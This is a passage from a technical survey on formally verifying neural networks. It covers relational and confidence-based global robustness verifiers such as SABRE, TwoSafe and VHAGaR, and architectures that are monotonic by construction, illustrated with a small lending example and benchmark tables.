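If x = (0.95, 0.2) and t = (0.1, −0.1) in the worked example, the generator clips the second input to (1, 0.1), and the scores are 1.9 and 2.0. With ε = 0.2, the checker outputs 0.1, so this pair is acceptable. The two copies of the network contain four ReLUs, and the clipping and the absolute value add five more, but this overhead matters little for a large network.

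Other properties need other auxiliary networks. For a Lipschitz bound, the checker subtracts the output distance from K times the input distance. For monotonicity, the generator uses a minimum and a maximum to sort two values of the monotone feature, and should give both inputs the same values for all other features. For fairness, the generator makes a copy of the same person's record for each possible value of the protected attribute, so an attribute with five categories requires five copies of the network. The checker can also combine conditions, using a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or", to express properties such as "the labels agree or one of the outputs is an abstention".

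A proof or counterexample for the larger network applies directly to the original property, so the approach is complete whenever the verifier is. Boetius and Leue pointed to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that already accepts such composed networks, but they ran no experiments and expected that specialised techniques would still be necessary. An existing verifier can accept the problem as input but may not make use of the fact that the two copies behave almost identically.

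### Tracking the difference between the copies

*Zonotopes* show how much precision a verifier loses when it bounds each copy of the network separately. A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the worked example, income is 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and age is 0.5 + 0.5·e2. The first neuron outputs 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2. For the unstable second neuron, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses 0.5 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.5·e3, where the new term e3 covers the approximation error. The score is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, 1.5 + 0.75·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.5·e3, which lies between 0 and 3.

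Two scores from this range can differ by 3. Subtracting the two zonotopes still overestimates the difference, even when both copies receive the same input. The terms in e1 and e2 cancel, but each copy has its own e3, so the computed difference ranges from −1 to 1 when the true difference is 0.

Wang and colleagues avoid this loss by adding a variable for the difference between the copies at every neuron. Let d be the difference in a neuron's weighted sum and r the difference in its output. ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so r always lies between 0 and d. If d can range from −D to D, two parallel lines enclose all the possibilities:

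d/2 − D/2 ≤ r ≤ d/2 + D/2.

In the worked example, let Δ1 and Δ2 be the differences in income and age, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The first neuron's output differs by exactly Δ1 + Δ2. For the second neuron, d = Δ1 − Δ2 and D = 0.2, so its output differs by at most (Δ1 − Δ2)/2 + 0.1. The score therefore differs by at most 1.5·Δ1 + 0.5·Δ2 + 0.1, which is never more than 0.3. Tracking only an interval for each difference gives a looser bound of 0.4.

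| How the verifier bounds the score difference | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate zonotope for each copy | 3 | 3 |
| MIP with linked inputs, before any splitting | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| An interval for each neuron's difference | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Two parallel lines for each neuron's difference | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| The same, after splitting on the sign of d | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| True maximum | 0.2 | 0.02 |

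The first two bounds hardly improve when the inputs move closer together, because the error in approximating an unstable neuron depends on the size of the whole domain. The error in approximating a difference, by contrast, shrinks with δ regardless of the domain's size, which makes difference tracking especially useful for global properties.

Wang and colleagues also cut the network into short blocks of layers and solve a small linear program for each. In their two-input example, the true maximum difference is 0.2. Working block by block gave a bound of 1.5 without the difference variables and 0.3 with them. Their linear relaxation lowered the bound to 0.275. On larger networks, their method certified more than 5,000 neurons in five hours.

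The method is sound but not complete. It always returns a proven limit on the output change, but the limit may be higher than the true maximum. If the limit exceeds the allowed ε, the user can't tell whether the network violates the property or the approximation is too coarse.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

The last row of bounds in the table comes from two cases. If Δ1 − Δ2 is positive or zero, the second neuron's output differs by at most Δ1 − Δ2. The score then differs by at most (Δ1 + Δ2) + (Δ1 − Δ2) = 2·Δ1, which is at most 0.2. If Δ1 − Δ2 is negative, the second neuron can't add to the difference, so the score differs by at most Δ1 + Δ2, which is also at most 0.2.

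*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* introduced SABRE, a verifier that builds on this idea, in August 2026. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier verifier that combines the two parallel lines with bounds on each copy. For example, if the bounds show that a neuron is off in both copies, RaVeN sets its output difference to exactly 0. If RaVeN's bound is too loose to prove the property, SABRE runs the network on the suspected counterexample. If the violation is not real, SABRE selects a neuron, splits the problem by the sign of d, and repeats these steps on both halves.

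SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. It bases the estimate on the dual of the linear program, a companion problem that shows how much each neuron contributes to the bound. When neurons were chosen at random instead, SABRE settled 44 problems rather than 67 on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and 9 rather than 33 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images.

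The full test had 817 problems. In the table below, the last two counts include only problems that RaVeN had not resolved. The "on/off" method splits on whether a neuron is on or off in one copy, as the earlier relational verifier RABBit does. Times are averages, given as a share of the time limit.

| Data set | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN settled | SABRE added | On/off splitting added | Time limit | Time: RaVeN, SABRE |
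|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 7 min | 0.8%, 20.5% |
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 10 min | 0.9%, 23.0% |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 10 min | 9.6%, 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 30–120 min | 2.4%, 46.8% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 30–120 min | 2.2%, 39.1% |

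RaVeN settled 115 problems and SABRE another 204, leaving 498 of the 817 (61%) unsettled. On/off splitting added only 93, but it did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10. Its advantage came from the smallest input distance, 1/256, where it settled 16 problems and SABRE settled 5. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and on/off splitting settled 4. The CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the others, and SABRE's developers think each sign split therefore achieves little when the differences are small.

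By the definitions used so far, the properties considered for the image networks are local rather than global, although they compare two inputs. Their domain is a small box around one seed image, in which each pixel can change by at most 12/256 of its range. Both inputs can vary within the box, but a proof covers nothing outside it. Only the ACAS Xu problems take their domain from the system's operating ranges.

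SABRE is incomplete even with unlimited time. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. If x rises by 0.1, each neuron's output rises by between 0 and 0.1. The relaxation doesn't require these two rises to be equal, so it allows the network's output to change by 0.1, and there is no sign left to split. On/off splitting would eventually make both neurons linear and prove that the output never changes. So when SABRE returns "unknown", a different kind of split may help even if more time doesn't.

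### Proving robustness only for confident decisions

The verifiers above prove limits on how much a score can change. Athavale and colleagues instead verify a classifier's labels, but only where the network is confident. They define confidence as the largest probability produced by the *softmax* function, which turns the classes' raw scores, called *logits*, into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

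There are two versions of the requirement for inputs within δ of each other:

- **Asymmetric:** if one of the two inputs has confidence above a threshold, both must get the same label.
- **Symmetric:** if both inputs have confidence above the threshold, both must get the same label.

Athavale and colleagues introduced the asymmetric version, and *Differential Zonotopes* added the symmetric one. Suppose the lender in the worked example gives "approve" the logit f(x) − 1 and "reject" the logit 0. The confidence is then 50% at a score of 1 and rises to 73% at scores of 0 and 2. With δ = 0.1, neighbours' scores differ by at most 0.2, so an applicant with a score above 1.2 (a confidence above 55%) can't have a rejected neighbour. Likewise, a rejected applicant with a score below 0.8 can't have an approved neighbour, so the asymmetric property holds for thresholds from 55% up. The symmetric property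 holds from 52.5% up, because two scores on opposite sides of the cut-off, each more than 0.1 away from it, would differ by more than 0.2.

The symmetric version is easier to satisfy, but it protects people only if the lender doesn't act on unconfident decisions. Otherwise, a small change could turn a confident approval into an unconfident rejection that the lender still acts on. Both versions can also hold trivially, when no input reaches the confidence threshold. In the worked example, no applicant's confidence exceeds 73%, so a proof with a higher threshold is valid but covers no applicants.

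Athavale and colleagues built the first verifier for this property by encoding the two copies in Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise linear networks. Marabou can't handle softmax, so they approximated it by applying a curve of 35 straight segments to the leading class's advantage over the runner-up. The same advantage can correspond to different probabilities, depending on how close the remaining classes are. With n classes, the error from this can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small error from the segments. The formula gives 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five, so they limited the method to between two and five classes.

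On a German credit data set, the verifier took 45 seconds to prove that a small network was globally robust for confidence above 75%. On COMPAS, where the network had three classes, it took almost three hours to prove fairness with respect to ethnicity for confidence above 99.9%. The verifier also found a real counterexample with a confidence of 96.9%. Between these two values, the user doesn't know whether the network is fair. This gap comes from the softmax approximation, so Marabou's completeness doesn't remove it.

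**TwoSafe.** *Differential Zonotopes* presented this verifier in June 2026. It follows both copies and their difference together, using zonotopes for all three. The starting point has to cover exactly the pairs of inputs that are within δ of each other. For income in the worked example, TwoSafe uses:

- first applicant: 0.5 + 0.45·e + 0.05·a
- second applicant: 0.5 + 0.45·e + 0.05·b
- difference: 0.05·a − 0.05·b

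Here e, a and b are noise terms between −1 and 1. The shared term e shifts both incomes by the same amount, while a and b each shift one income by up to 0.05. Each income can take any value from 0 to 1, and the two differ by at most 0.1. Simpler encodings can give wrong results. If both incomes depended only on e, the verifier would check only identical incomes and could miss a violation. If the second income were the first plus a free shift, it could range from −0.1 to 1.1, which might produce counterexamples outside the domain.

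After following these quantities through the network, TwoSafe uses linear programs to check whether the two copies could choose different classes with enough confidence. It replaces the softmax condition with a weaker one, which requires the chosen class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), where τ is the confidence threshold. For example, the logit of a class with more than 90% probability leads by at least about 2.2, however many classes there are.

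If the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the range of a noise term, e. This gives the income ranges 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, which overlap enough to keep every pair. Cutting the incomes at 0.5 and giving both copies the same half would miss a pair such as 0.48 and 0.52.

The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for each network within two hours. The lowest it tried was 60%.

| Network | ReLUs | δ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
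|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 7 | 0.1 | 60%, in 1.5 s | 60%, in 2.0 s |
| Particle classification at CERN | 80 | 0.001 | 90%, in 0.7 s | 80%, in 58 s |
| ACAS Xu, part of the domain | 300 | 0.001 | 70%, in 6,742 s | 60%, in 6,914 s |
| Human activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 60%, in 1.4 s | 60%, in 11 s |
| Human activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 99%, in 2.5 s | 90%, in 11 s |

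*Differential Zonotopes* puts the previous limit for confidence-based verification at 15 ReLUs, although Athavale and colleagues say their networks had up to 50 neurons. Their verifier also proved the bar exam network robust, but on the three larger networks it ran out of time or memory, or returned counterexamples that weren't real.

In these tests, the number of neurons poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The activity recognition network has 561 inputs, and for every property TwoSafe proved on it, TwoSafe covered the entire normalised input box without splitting. The network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The CERN network has less than a sixth as many ReLUs, but TwoSafe timed out on it at 60% and 70%.

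The ACAS Xu result, for a network with six layers of 50 neurons, is weaker than it looks because three of the five inputs were confined to narrow ranges. The proof may also hold only because no input in those ranges reaches the confidence threshold. TwoSafe found none that did, but its search was a quick check of the centres of regions, so such inputs may exist.

TwoSafe is sound but is not guaranteed to be complete. A timeout leaves the user with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The most practical response is often to try a higher threshold, a smaller δ or the symmetric version. On the activity recognition network with δ = 0.01 and a threshold of 90%, the asymmetric check timed out, but the symmetric one succeeded in 11 seconds.

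*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* introduced **VHAGaR**, a verifier that searches for its own confidence threshold. It measures confidence as the gap between the two highest logits, which avoids softmax, and looks for the smallest gap above which a given change to the input can never alter the label. In the worked example, this gap is 0.2. VHAGaR handles small changes to every pixel and six other kinds of image change, such as shifting the picture or blacking out part of it.

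VHAGaR searches with a two-copy MIP and two additions. First, it identifies dependencies between the copies that rule out some combinations of neuron states. For example, if a black square covers part of the image, a first-layer neuron that sees only uncovered pixels must have the same state in both copies. Second, it runs an attack that searches for vulnerable inputs across the whole domain instead of starting from a given image. Each vulnerable input the attack finds raises the lower bound on the gap, while the MIP solver lowers the upper bound. The two additions made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster than the MIP alone.

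One test looked for the confidence threshold above which a digit classifier's "2" can never be turned into a "3" by a 3-by-3 black square at the centre of the image. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within three hours, while the MIP alone still had a gap of 10.1 between its bounds and Marabou had a gap of 86.6. Methods that only sampled images gave thresholds about a third of the true value, so relying on them would have meant trusting some decisions that the square can change. Over all the tests, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, so a general-purpose verifier may accept a two-copy problem without getting close to an answer.

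The exact MIP makes VHAGaR complete in principle, and stopping it early still gives usable bounds. Decisions with a gap above the upper bound are provably stable, and for any threshold below the lower bound, a counterexample exists. Nothing is known about thresholds in between. A user can rely on decisions above the upper bound and send the rest to a person for review, though that may be most of them if the bound is high.

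## How can a network be built so that it is always monotonic?

A network is always monotonic if its architecture gives a monotonic function for every possible setting of the weights. The full guarantee then holds whatever weights training produces, so nobody has to run a verifier, which can take hours on a trained network and still return "unknown". The architecture must also be flexible enough to fit the monotonic functions needed for real data, which is hard to achieve.

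### Non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations

The oldest recipe has two conditions. No weight may be negative, although biases may be, and every activation function must be non-decreasing, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are. The proof that such a network is monotonic goes by induction over the layers:

1. Raising any feature never lowers any of the inputs, so each input is itself a non-decreasing function of the features.
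2. Suppose this is true of every value in one layer. A neuron in the next layer multiplies those values by non-negative weights and adds them, so raising a feature can't lower the sum. The bias only shifts the sum, and a non-decreasing activation preserves its order.
3. Every value in the next layer is therefore non-decreasing too, and repeating the step reaches the output.

The proof doesn't use the limits of the box, so the guarantee covers every real input. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes the usual way to keep the weights non-negative during training. The program stores an unrestricted number v for each weight and uses |v| or v² in the network, so ordinary gradient-based training still works. If the output should fall as a feature rises, the developer reverses the sign of that feature first.

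The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with a negative weight can still be monotonic on its declared domain. In the worked example, the second neuron gives age a weight of −1, yet the network is monotonic on the unit square. When age rises, the first neuron's output rises by at least as much as the second neuron's output falls, because the first neuron is on everywhere in the square. Monotonicity can fail outside the square. For example, at income 0, raising age from −1 to 0 lowers the network's output from 1 to 0.

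### Why ReLU makes this recipe too restrictive

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. ReLU is convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights, or applying ReLU to a convex function, gives another convex function. By the same induction as before, every ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex.

In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) use the square root as an example of a function that a convex network can't approximate closely. A convex function's value at 1/4 is at most three quarters of its value at 0 plus one quarter of its value at 1. If the network is exact at 0 and 1, its value at 1/4 is therefore at most 0.25, but the true square root is 0.5. However the error is spread over the three points, it is at least 1/8 at one of them. This limit matters to a lender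 because an extra 1,000 of income usually makes less difference for a rich applicant than for a poor one, and a convex score can't level off in this way.

ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't even produce every convex monotonic function. Raising a feature can switch neurons on but never off, and every neuron that is on adds a non-negative amount to the slope, so a higher income can't weaken the effect of age. But in the worked example, going from the youngest to the oldest applicant adds 1 to the score at income 0 and nothing at income 1. Every such network therefore misses the example's score by at least 1/4 at one of the square's four corners.

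An early solution to this problem was the min-max network, which Joseph Sill introduced in 1998. It computes several groups of weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the largest sum in each group, and outputs the smallest of these results. The minimum lets the function bend downwards, and with enough groups the network can approximate any monotonic function on the unit cube. The worked example is a min-max network with a single group, containing 2·x1 and x1 + x2. A single weighted sum determines the output at any one input, so a training step on that input adjusts only that sum's weights.

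A lattice stores an output value at each corner of a grid and interpolates between the corners. It is monotonic if the stored values never fall from one corner to the next as a monotonic feature increases. Checking this for the worked example's four corners, which hold 0, 2, 1 and 2, takes four comparisons. But a grid with two values for each of 28 features has about 268 million corners, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

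Bounded activations, such as sigmoid and tanh, level off at both ends, so they have both convex and concave parts. The simplest is the threshold function, which outputs 1 if its input is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers of threshold neurons with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function on the unit cube. The best earlier construction needed d + 1 layers for d features.

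Two layers are enough for unrestricted networks but not for monotonic ones. Suppose the applicants at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) should score 0 and the one at (0.5, 0.5) should score 1. These scores are consistent with monotonicity, because the last applicant has a higher income than one of the applicants at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a higher age than the other. However, a threshold neuron with non-negative weights that is on at (0.5, 0.5) is also on at (1, 0) or (0, 1), whichever has the more heavily weighted feature. If that neuron is off at (0, 0) and adds to the score, it also raises the score of an applicant who should score 0. The network therefore cannot score the applicant at (0.5, 0.5) higher than the one at (0, 0) without making this error.

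Networks with bounded activations are also hard to train. Sartor and colleagues explain that a sigmoid layer outputs only positive numbers, so with non-negative weights, none of them cancel out when summed. The next layer receives large sums, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradients used in training nearly vanish. In their test on a function of one input, a ten-layer sigmoid network started with an average gradient of about 0.001. ReLU networks with non-negative weights had the opposite problem, with an average gradient of 3,311.

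### Alternating activations that level off on different sides

Sartor and colleagues showed that an activation doesn't have to be bounded on both sides. ReLU saturates on the left, meaning it approaches a finite value as its input goes to minus infinity. Its point reflection, −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z), is also non-decreasing but saturates on the right and bends downwards. Applying the reflection and then ReLU gives a bounded step. For large α, ReLU(min(0, α·z) + 1) is 0 when z is below −1/α and 1 when z is at least 0.

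Their theorem covers networks with three hidden layers and an output layer, non-negative weights, and non-decreasing activations that saturate on alternating sides. Such a network can fit any finite monotonic data set as closely as desired. The proof builds the network explicitly. With ReLU in the first and third hidden layers and its reflection in the second, it works as follows, after sorting the data points by output and putting the lower point first if two comparable points tie:

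1. **First layer.** For every earlier point a and later point b, some feature is higher in b than in a. Otherwise b would have to come first. A neuron with a very large weight on that feature outputs 0 on a's side of a threshold and a huge number on b's side.
2. **Second layer.** Neuron i adds up the comparisons between point i and all later points. If any of them is huge, the reflected ReLU outputs 0. If all are 0, the neuron outputs a fixed negative number. It therefore marks a region that contains point i but no later point.
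3. **Third layer.** Neuron i outputs a fixed positive number if the input lies in none of the regions belonging to earlier points, and 0 otherwise. Among the data points, it is on at point i and all later ones.
4. **Output layer.** Each third-layer neuron contributes the rise in output from the previous data point to its own. These rises are never negative, so the weights satisfy the constraint, and the rises up to point i add up to the correct output there.

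For the four applicants above, we can set all the thresholds to 0.25. The resulting network gives a score of 1 when both features exceed 0.25 and 0 when either is below it.

A monotonic network can approximate a continuous monotonic function if it is fitted to data points that give the function's values on a fine grid. Inside each grid cell, the function and the network both stay between the values they share at the lowest and highest corners, so they can't differ by more than the function changes across the cell.

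This proves that a suitable network exists, but it may be enormous. For threshold networks, Mikulincer and Reichman give a size of (d + 2)·(L·√d/ε)^d neurons, where d is the number of features, L is the function's Lipschitz constant and ε is the permitted error. With 13 features, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.6 × 10^21 neurons.

The theorem implies that a four-layer ReLU network with only non-positive weights can approximate every continuous monotonic function. The minus signs of two successive layers cancel, and the ReLU between them acts like its reflection, −ReLU(−x). The network is therefore equivalent to one with non-negative weights and alternating activations. If all its weights were non-negative instead, the ReLU network could represent only convex functions. But networks with non-positive weights aren't necessarily easy to train. If the inputs are non-negative and the biases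 are zero at the start of training, every first-layer sum is at or below 0, so the entire layer outputs 0.

Sartor and colleagues avoid constraining the weights at all by using layers of the form

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

Here σ is the activation, W is an unrestricted weight matrix, and W⁺ and W⁻ keep its positive and negative entries respectively, with zeros elsewhere. With ReLU, a weight of 2 contributes 2·ReLU(x), and a weight of −2 contributes −2·ReLU(−x), which equals 2·min(0, x). Both are non-decreasing. A weight's sign determines the side on which its contribution levels off, so training can choose that side separately for every connection. In the ten-layer test, the average starting gradient was 1.26, and the larger experiments used an unadjusted standard initialisation.

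The approximation theorem works for any non-decreasing activation that saturates on at least one side, including ELU and softplus, two smooth relatives of ReLU. GELU and SiLU, common in language models, don't qualify because they decrease before they increase. Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, preserves monotonicity but doesn't saturate. Sartor and colleagues leave open whether it can replace ReLU here.

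Most data sets have only a few monotonic features. For these data sets, the architecture combines the monotonic layers with ordinary "free" layers, which process the remaining features and pass their results on. When the remaining features are fixed, the free layers' results are constant, so raising a monotonic feature still can't lower the output. The remaining features can have any effect that the free layers can express.

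### Limiting the slope and adding a linear term

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, introduced a method that permits negative weights throughout, and Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, developed it further. They start with a network g whose slope in each feature always lies between −λ and λ, which they ensure by rescaling the weights during training. They then add λ times each monotonic feature:

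f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of the monotonic features).

The slope of f in each monotonic feature lies between 0 and 2λ, so f can't decrease. The worked example already has this form with λ = 1. On the unit square, the first neuron's output is x1 + x2, so the score is ReLU(x1 − x2) + x1 + x2. The slope of ReLU(x1 − x2) in age is −1 or 0, and adding x1 + x2 raises it to 0 or 1. The alternating networks can only approximate the worked example, because its crease runs along the line x1 = x2, from lower left to upper right, and a neuron that is non-decreasing in both features can't switch on along such a line.

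The same construction also works for partial monotonicity. The developer leaves any feature without a monotonicity requirement out of the sum, so the output's slope with respect to that feature can lie anywhere between −λ and λ. For a feature that should lower the output, the developer subtracts the linear term instead of adding it.

The limit must apply to each feature's slope separately. If λ instead limited g's Euclidean slope (the square root of the sum of the squared slopes), f would still be monotonic. But g could not have a slope of −λ in two features at once, so f could never be flat in two monotonic features at the same point.

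The developer has to choose λ, and the output can't rise faster than 2λ in any monotonic feature. If λ is too small, the network can't fit steep changes, but the slope limit also guarantees a degree of robustness. The proof that these networks can approximate every monotonic function within the slope limit applies to only one way of rescaling the weights. Nolte and colleagues prefer another, for which they have only experimental evidence.

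Kitouni and colleagues warn about monotonic features that always change together in the data. If one feature is always the negative of another, no training example shows what happens when one rises and the other stays fixed. Requiring the output to increase with both features then makes the learning problem ill-posed.

They developed the method for the LHCb experiment at CERN, which must decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. Physicists want to keep unusually long-lived particles, which could be signs of unknown physics. In the simulated training data, however, particles that seemed to decay very far from the collision were mostly errors or background, so an unconstrained network learned to reject them. The monotonic network keeps them, but misses a few per cent of the particles it would have selected correctly without the constraint. According to Nolte and colleagues, LHCb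 uses it on about 40 terabits of data per second.

### Accuracy on five data sets

Sartor and colleagues compared their layer with earlier designs on five data sets. COMPAS and Loan Defaulter are the criminal-risk and loan data from *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*. The other three are used to predict the number of comments on a blog post (Blog Feedback), a car's fuel economy (AutoMPG) and a diagnosis (Heart Disease). "Constrained" and "scalable" monotonic networks, from 2023 and 2024, are other designs that restrict the weights. XGBoost is a widely used method based on decision trees.

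| Design | COMPAS, accuracy | Blog Feedback, error | Loan Defaulter, accuracy | AutoMPG, error | Heart Disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5 ± 0.1% | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary network, trained and then checked | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 0.159 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | – | – |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1% |
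| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2% |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4% |
| Constrained monotonic network | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0% |
| Scalable monotonic network | 69.3 ± 0.9% | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.1% | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88 ± 4% |
| Limited slope plus linear term | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2% |
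| W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1% |

The new layer has the best or tied-best result in every column, but its lead is mostly within the noise. On Heart Disease, it leads the next-best design by 4 points, which is more than the sum of the two error bars (3 points), but the data set has only 303 patients. On COMPAS, its 0.2-point lead equals the sum of the error bars. On Blog Feedback and AutoMPG, its lead is smaller than that sum, and on Loan Defaulter it ties.

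The gains over the older method of using non-negative weights with sigmoid are clearer, exceeding the combined error bars on Blog Feedback, AutoMPG and Heart Disease. On COMPAS and Loan Defaulter, the older method is only 0.2 points behind. The comparison includes no unconstrained neural network, so it can't show how much the monotonicity requirement reduces accuracy.

Monotonic networks for datasets like COMPAS can be very small. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy on COMPAS with 37 parameters. Liu and colleagues, who trained a network and then checked that it was monotonic, reached 68.8% with 23,112 parameters.

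### Some monotonic functions need exponentially larger networks

Restricting a network to non-negative weights can greatly increase the number of neurons it needs. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that, for some monotonic functions of d inputs, every threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some constant α > 0, to keep its error below 1/2 everywhere. If negative weights are allowed, the number of neurons needed grows only polynomially in d, even for a much smaller error.

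The proof comes from the theory of logic circuits. Éva Tardos found a function of graphs whose value never falls when the graph gains a link. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it with polynomially many gates, but circuits without NOT need exponentially many. Mikulincer and Reichman extend the function to inputs between 0 and 1 by treating each input as the probability that a particular link exists. The extended function gives the expected value of the original and is still monotonic.

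Suppose a small threshold network with non-negative weights approximates this function with an error below 1/2. For inputs of 0 and 1, rounding the network's output gives the exact value of Tardos's function. Replacing each neuron with a fairly small circuit of AND and OR gates would then give a small circuit that computes Tardos's function without NOT gates. No such circuit exists, so the small network can't exist either.

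The theorem shows that a sign constraint can make a network impractically large even when the network can still represent a function. It covers only threshold neurons, so it doesn't directly establish how large alternating ReLU networks must be, and it doesn't apply to the slope-plus-linear-term construction, which uses negative weights. The function in the theorem is also very different from anything a lender would use, and the benchmark results don't suggest that ordinary tabular data require huge monotonic networks.

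### Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has a learnable curve on each connection, whereas an ordinary network has a single number on each connection and a fixed activation at each neuron. A user can plot these curves to see how each value affects the next layer. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) presents a version of these networks that is monotonic for every parameter setting.

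The curves are splines, which join polynomial pieces smoothly, and a list of coefficients determines each curve's shape. If each coefficient is larger than the one before it, the curve increases. The first coefficient is a free number, and each later one equals the previous coefficient plus e raised to the power of another free number. Since the amount added is always positive, the coefficients stay in order during ordinary training. The network multiplies the curves by positive weights and adds ReLU terms that also have positive weights. An increasing spline can bend either way, so the functions don't have to be convex. MonoKAN, an earlier design, is monotonic only for some parameter settings, so its training has to move the parameters back to those settings.

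For partial monotonicity, where the output must be monotonic in only some features, the constraint applies to the connections from those features in the first layer and to all connections in later layers. The network reached an accuracy of 69.6% on COMPAS, 65.49% on Loan Defaulter and 89.6% on Heart Disease, with errors of 0.154 on Blog Feedback and 6.7 ± 4.2 on AutoMPG. These results are close to those of the best earlier designs. The network's main benefit is that users can inspect its curves.

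Krasnov and colleagues also proved that monotonic features can preserve the groups in a data set. Suppose a smooth function turns each input into N features and places the data in separate round clusters. A monotonic function with at most 2N features can keep the same data points together, though the clusters may be stretched. The proof splits each non-monotonic feature into an increasing and a decreasing part. For example, x − x², with x between 0 and 1, splits into x and −x². The new features are x and x², which are both increasing, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the original.

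This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, because the theorem covers only the number of output features, not the number of neurons needed to compute them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a monotonic prediction, because a later step that subtracts one feature from another can undo the monotonicity.

### Monotonicity can make other properties easier to prove

A monotonic function is largest at the top corner of a box and smallest at the bottom corner. In the worked example, one run at (1, 1) gives a score of 2, which proves that no score exceeds 2.5. Separate bounds on the two neurons couldn't prove this.

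Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this fact to prove that a changing system, such as traffic on a road network, never enters an unsafe state. They train a monotonic network B as a *barrier certificate*. B proves the system safe if it is below a fixed level δ at every starting state and above δ at every unsafe state, and no step of the system takes it from below δ to above δ.

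Checking the last condition at every state would be impossible, so Alavi and colleagues divide the states into boxes and check each box. In the simplest case, they check that if B is at most δ at the bottom corner, it is also at most δ after one step from the top corner. This covers every state x in the box. If B(x) is at most δ, so is B at the bottom corner, because B is no larger at lower states. The check then guarantees that B is at most δ after a step from the top corner. Because the system is monotonic, a step from x leads to a state no higher than the one reached from the top corner, so B is at most δ there too.

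A new variant of the min-max network can approximate any smooth enough monotonic function. It certified a power-grid model with 13,659 state variables in 13 minutes, using 13,666 simulator runs. On a population model, it handled 100 variables with 107 simulator runs, while the two competing methods succeeded with two variables but failed with three or more.

The proofs depend on three conditions. First, the system itself must be monotonic, which Alavi and colleagues assume from knowledge of its physics and don't prove from the simulator runs. Second, an unsafe state must stay unsafe when any of its variables increases, as with traffic density above a limit. Third, training must find a network that passes every check, which isn't guaranteed. If it fails, the user has no proof that the system is safe or that it is unsafe.

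### Only part of the language model is monotonic

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) applied sign constraints to T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. Like other transformers, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward sublayers then process each token's hidden state separately.

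Cooper and colleagues constrained only the feed-forward sublayers. They first fix a matrix A that converts a hidden state h into a set of coordinates, each meant to measure some aspect of meaning. The sublayer then computes

h + A†g(Ah),

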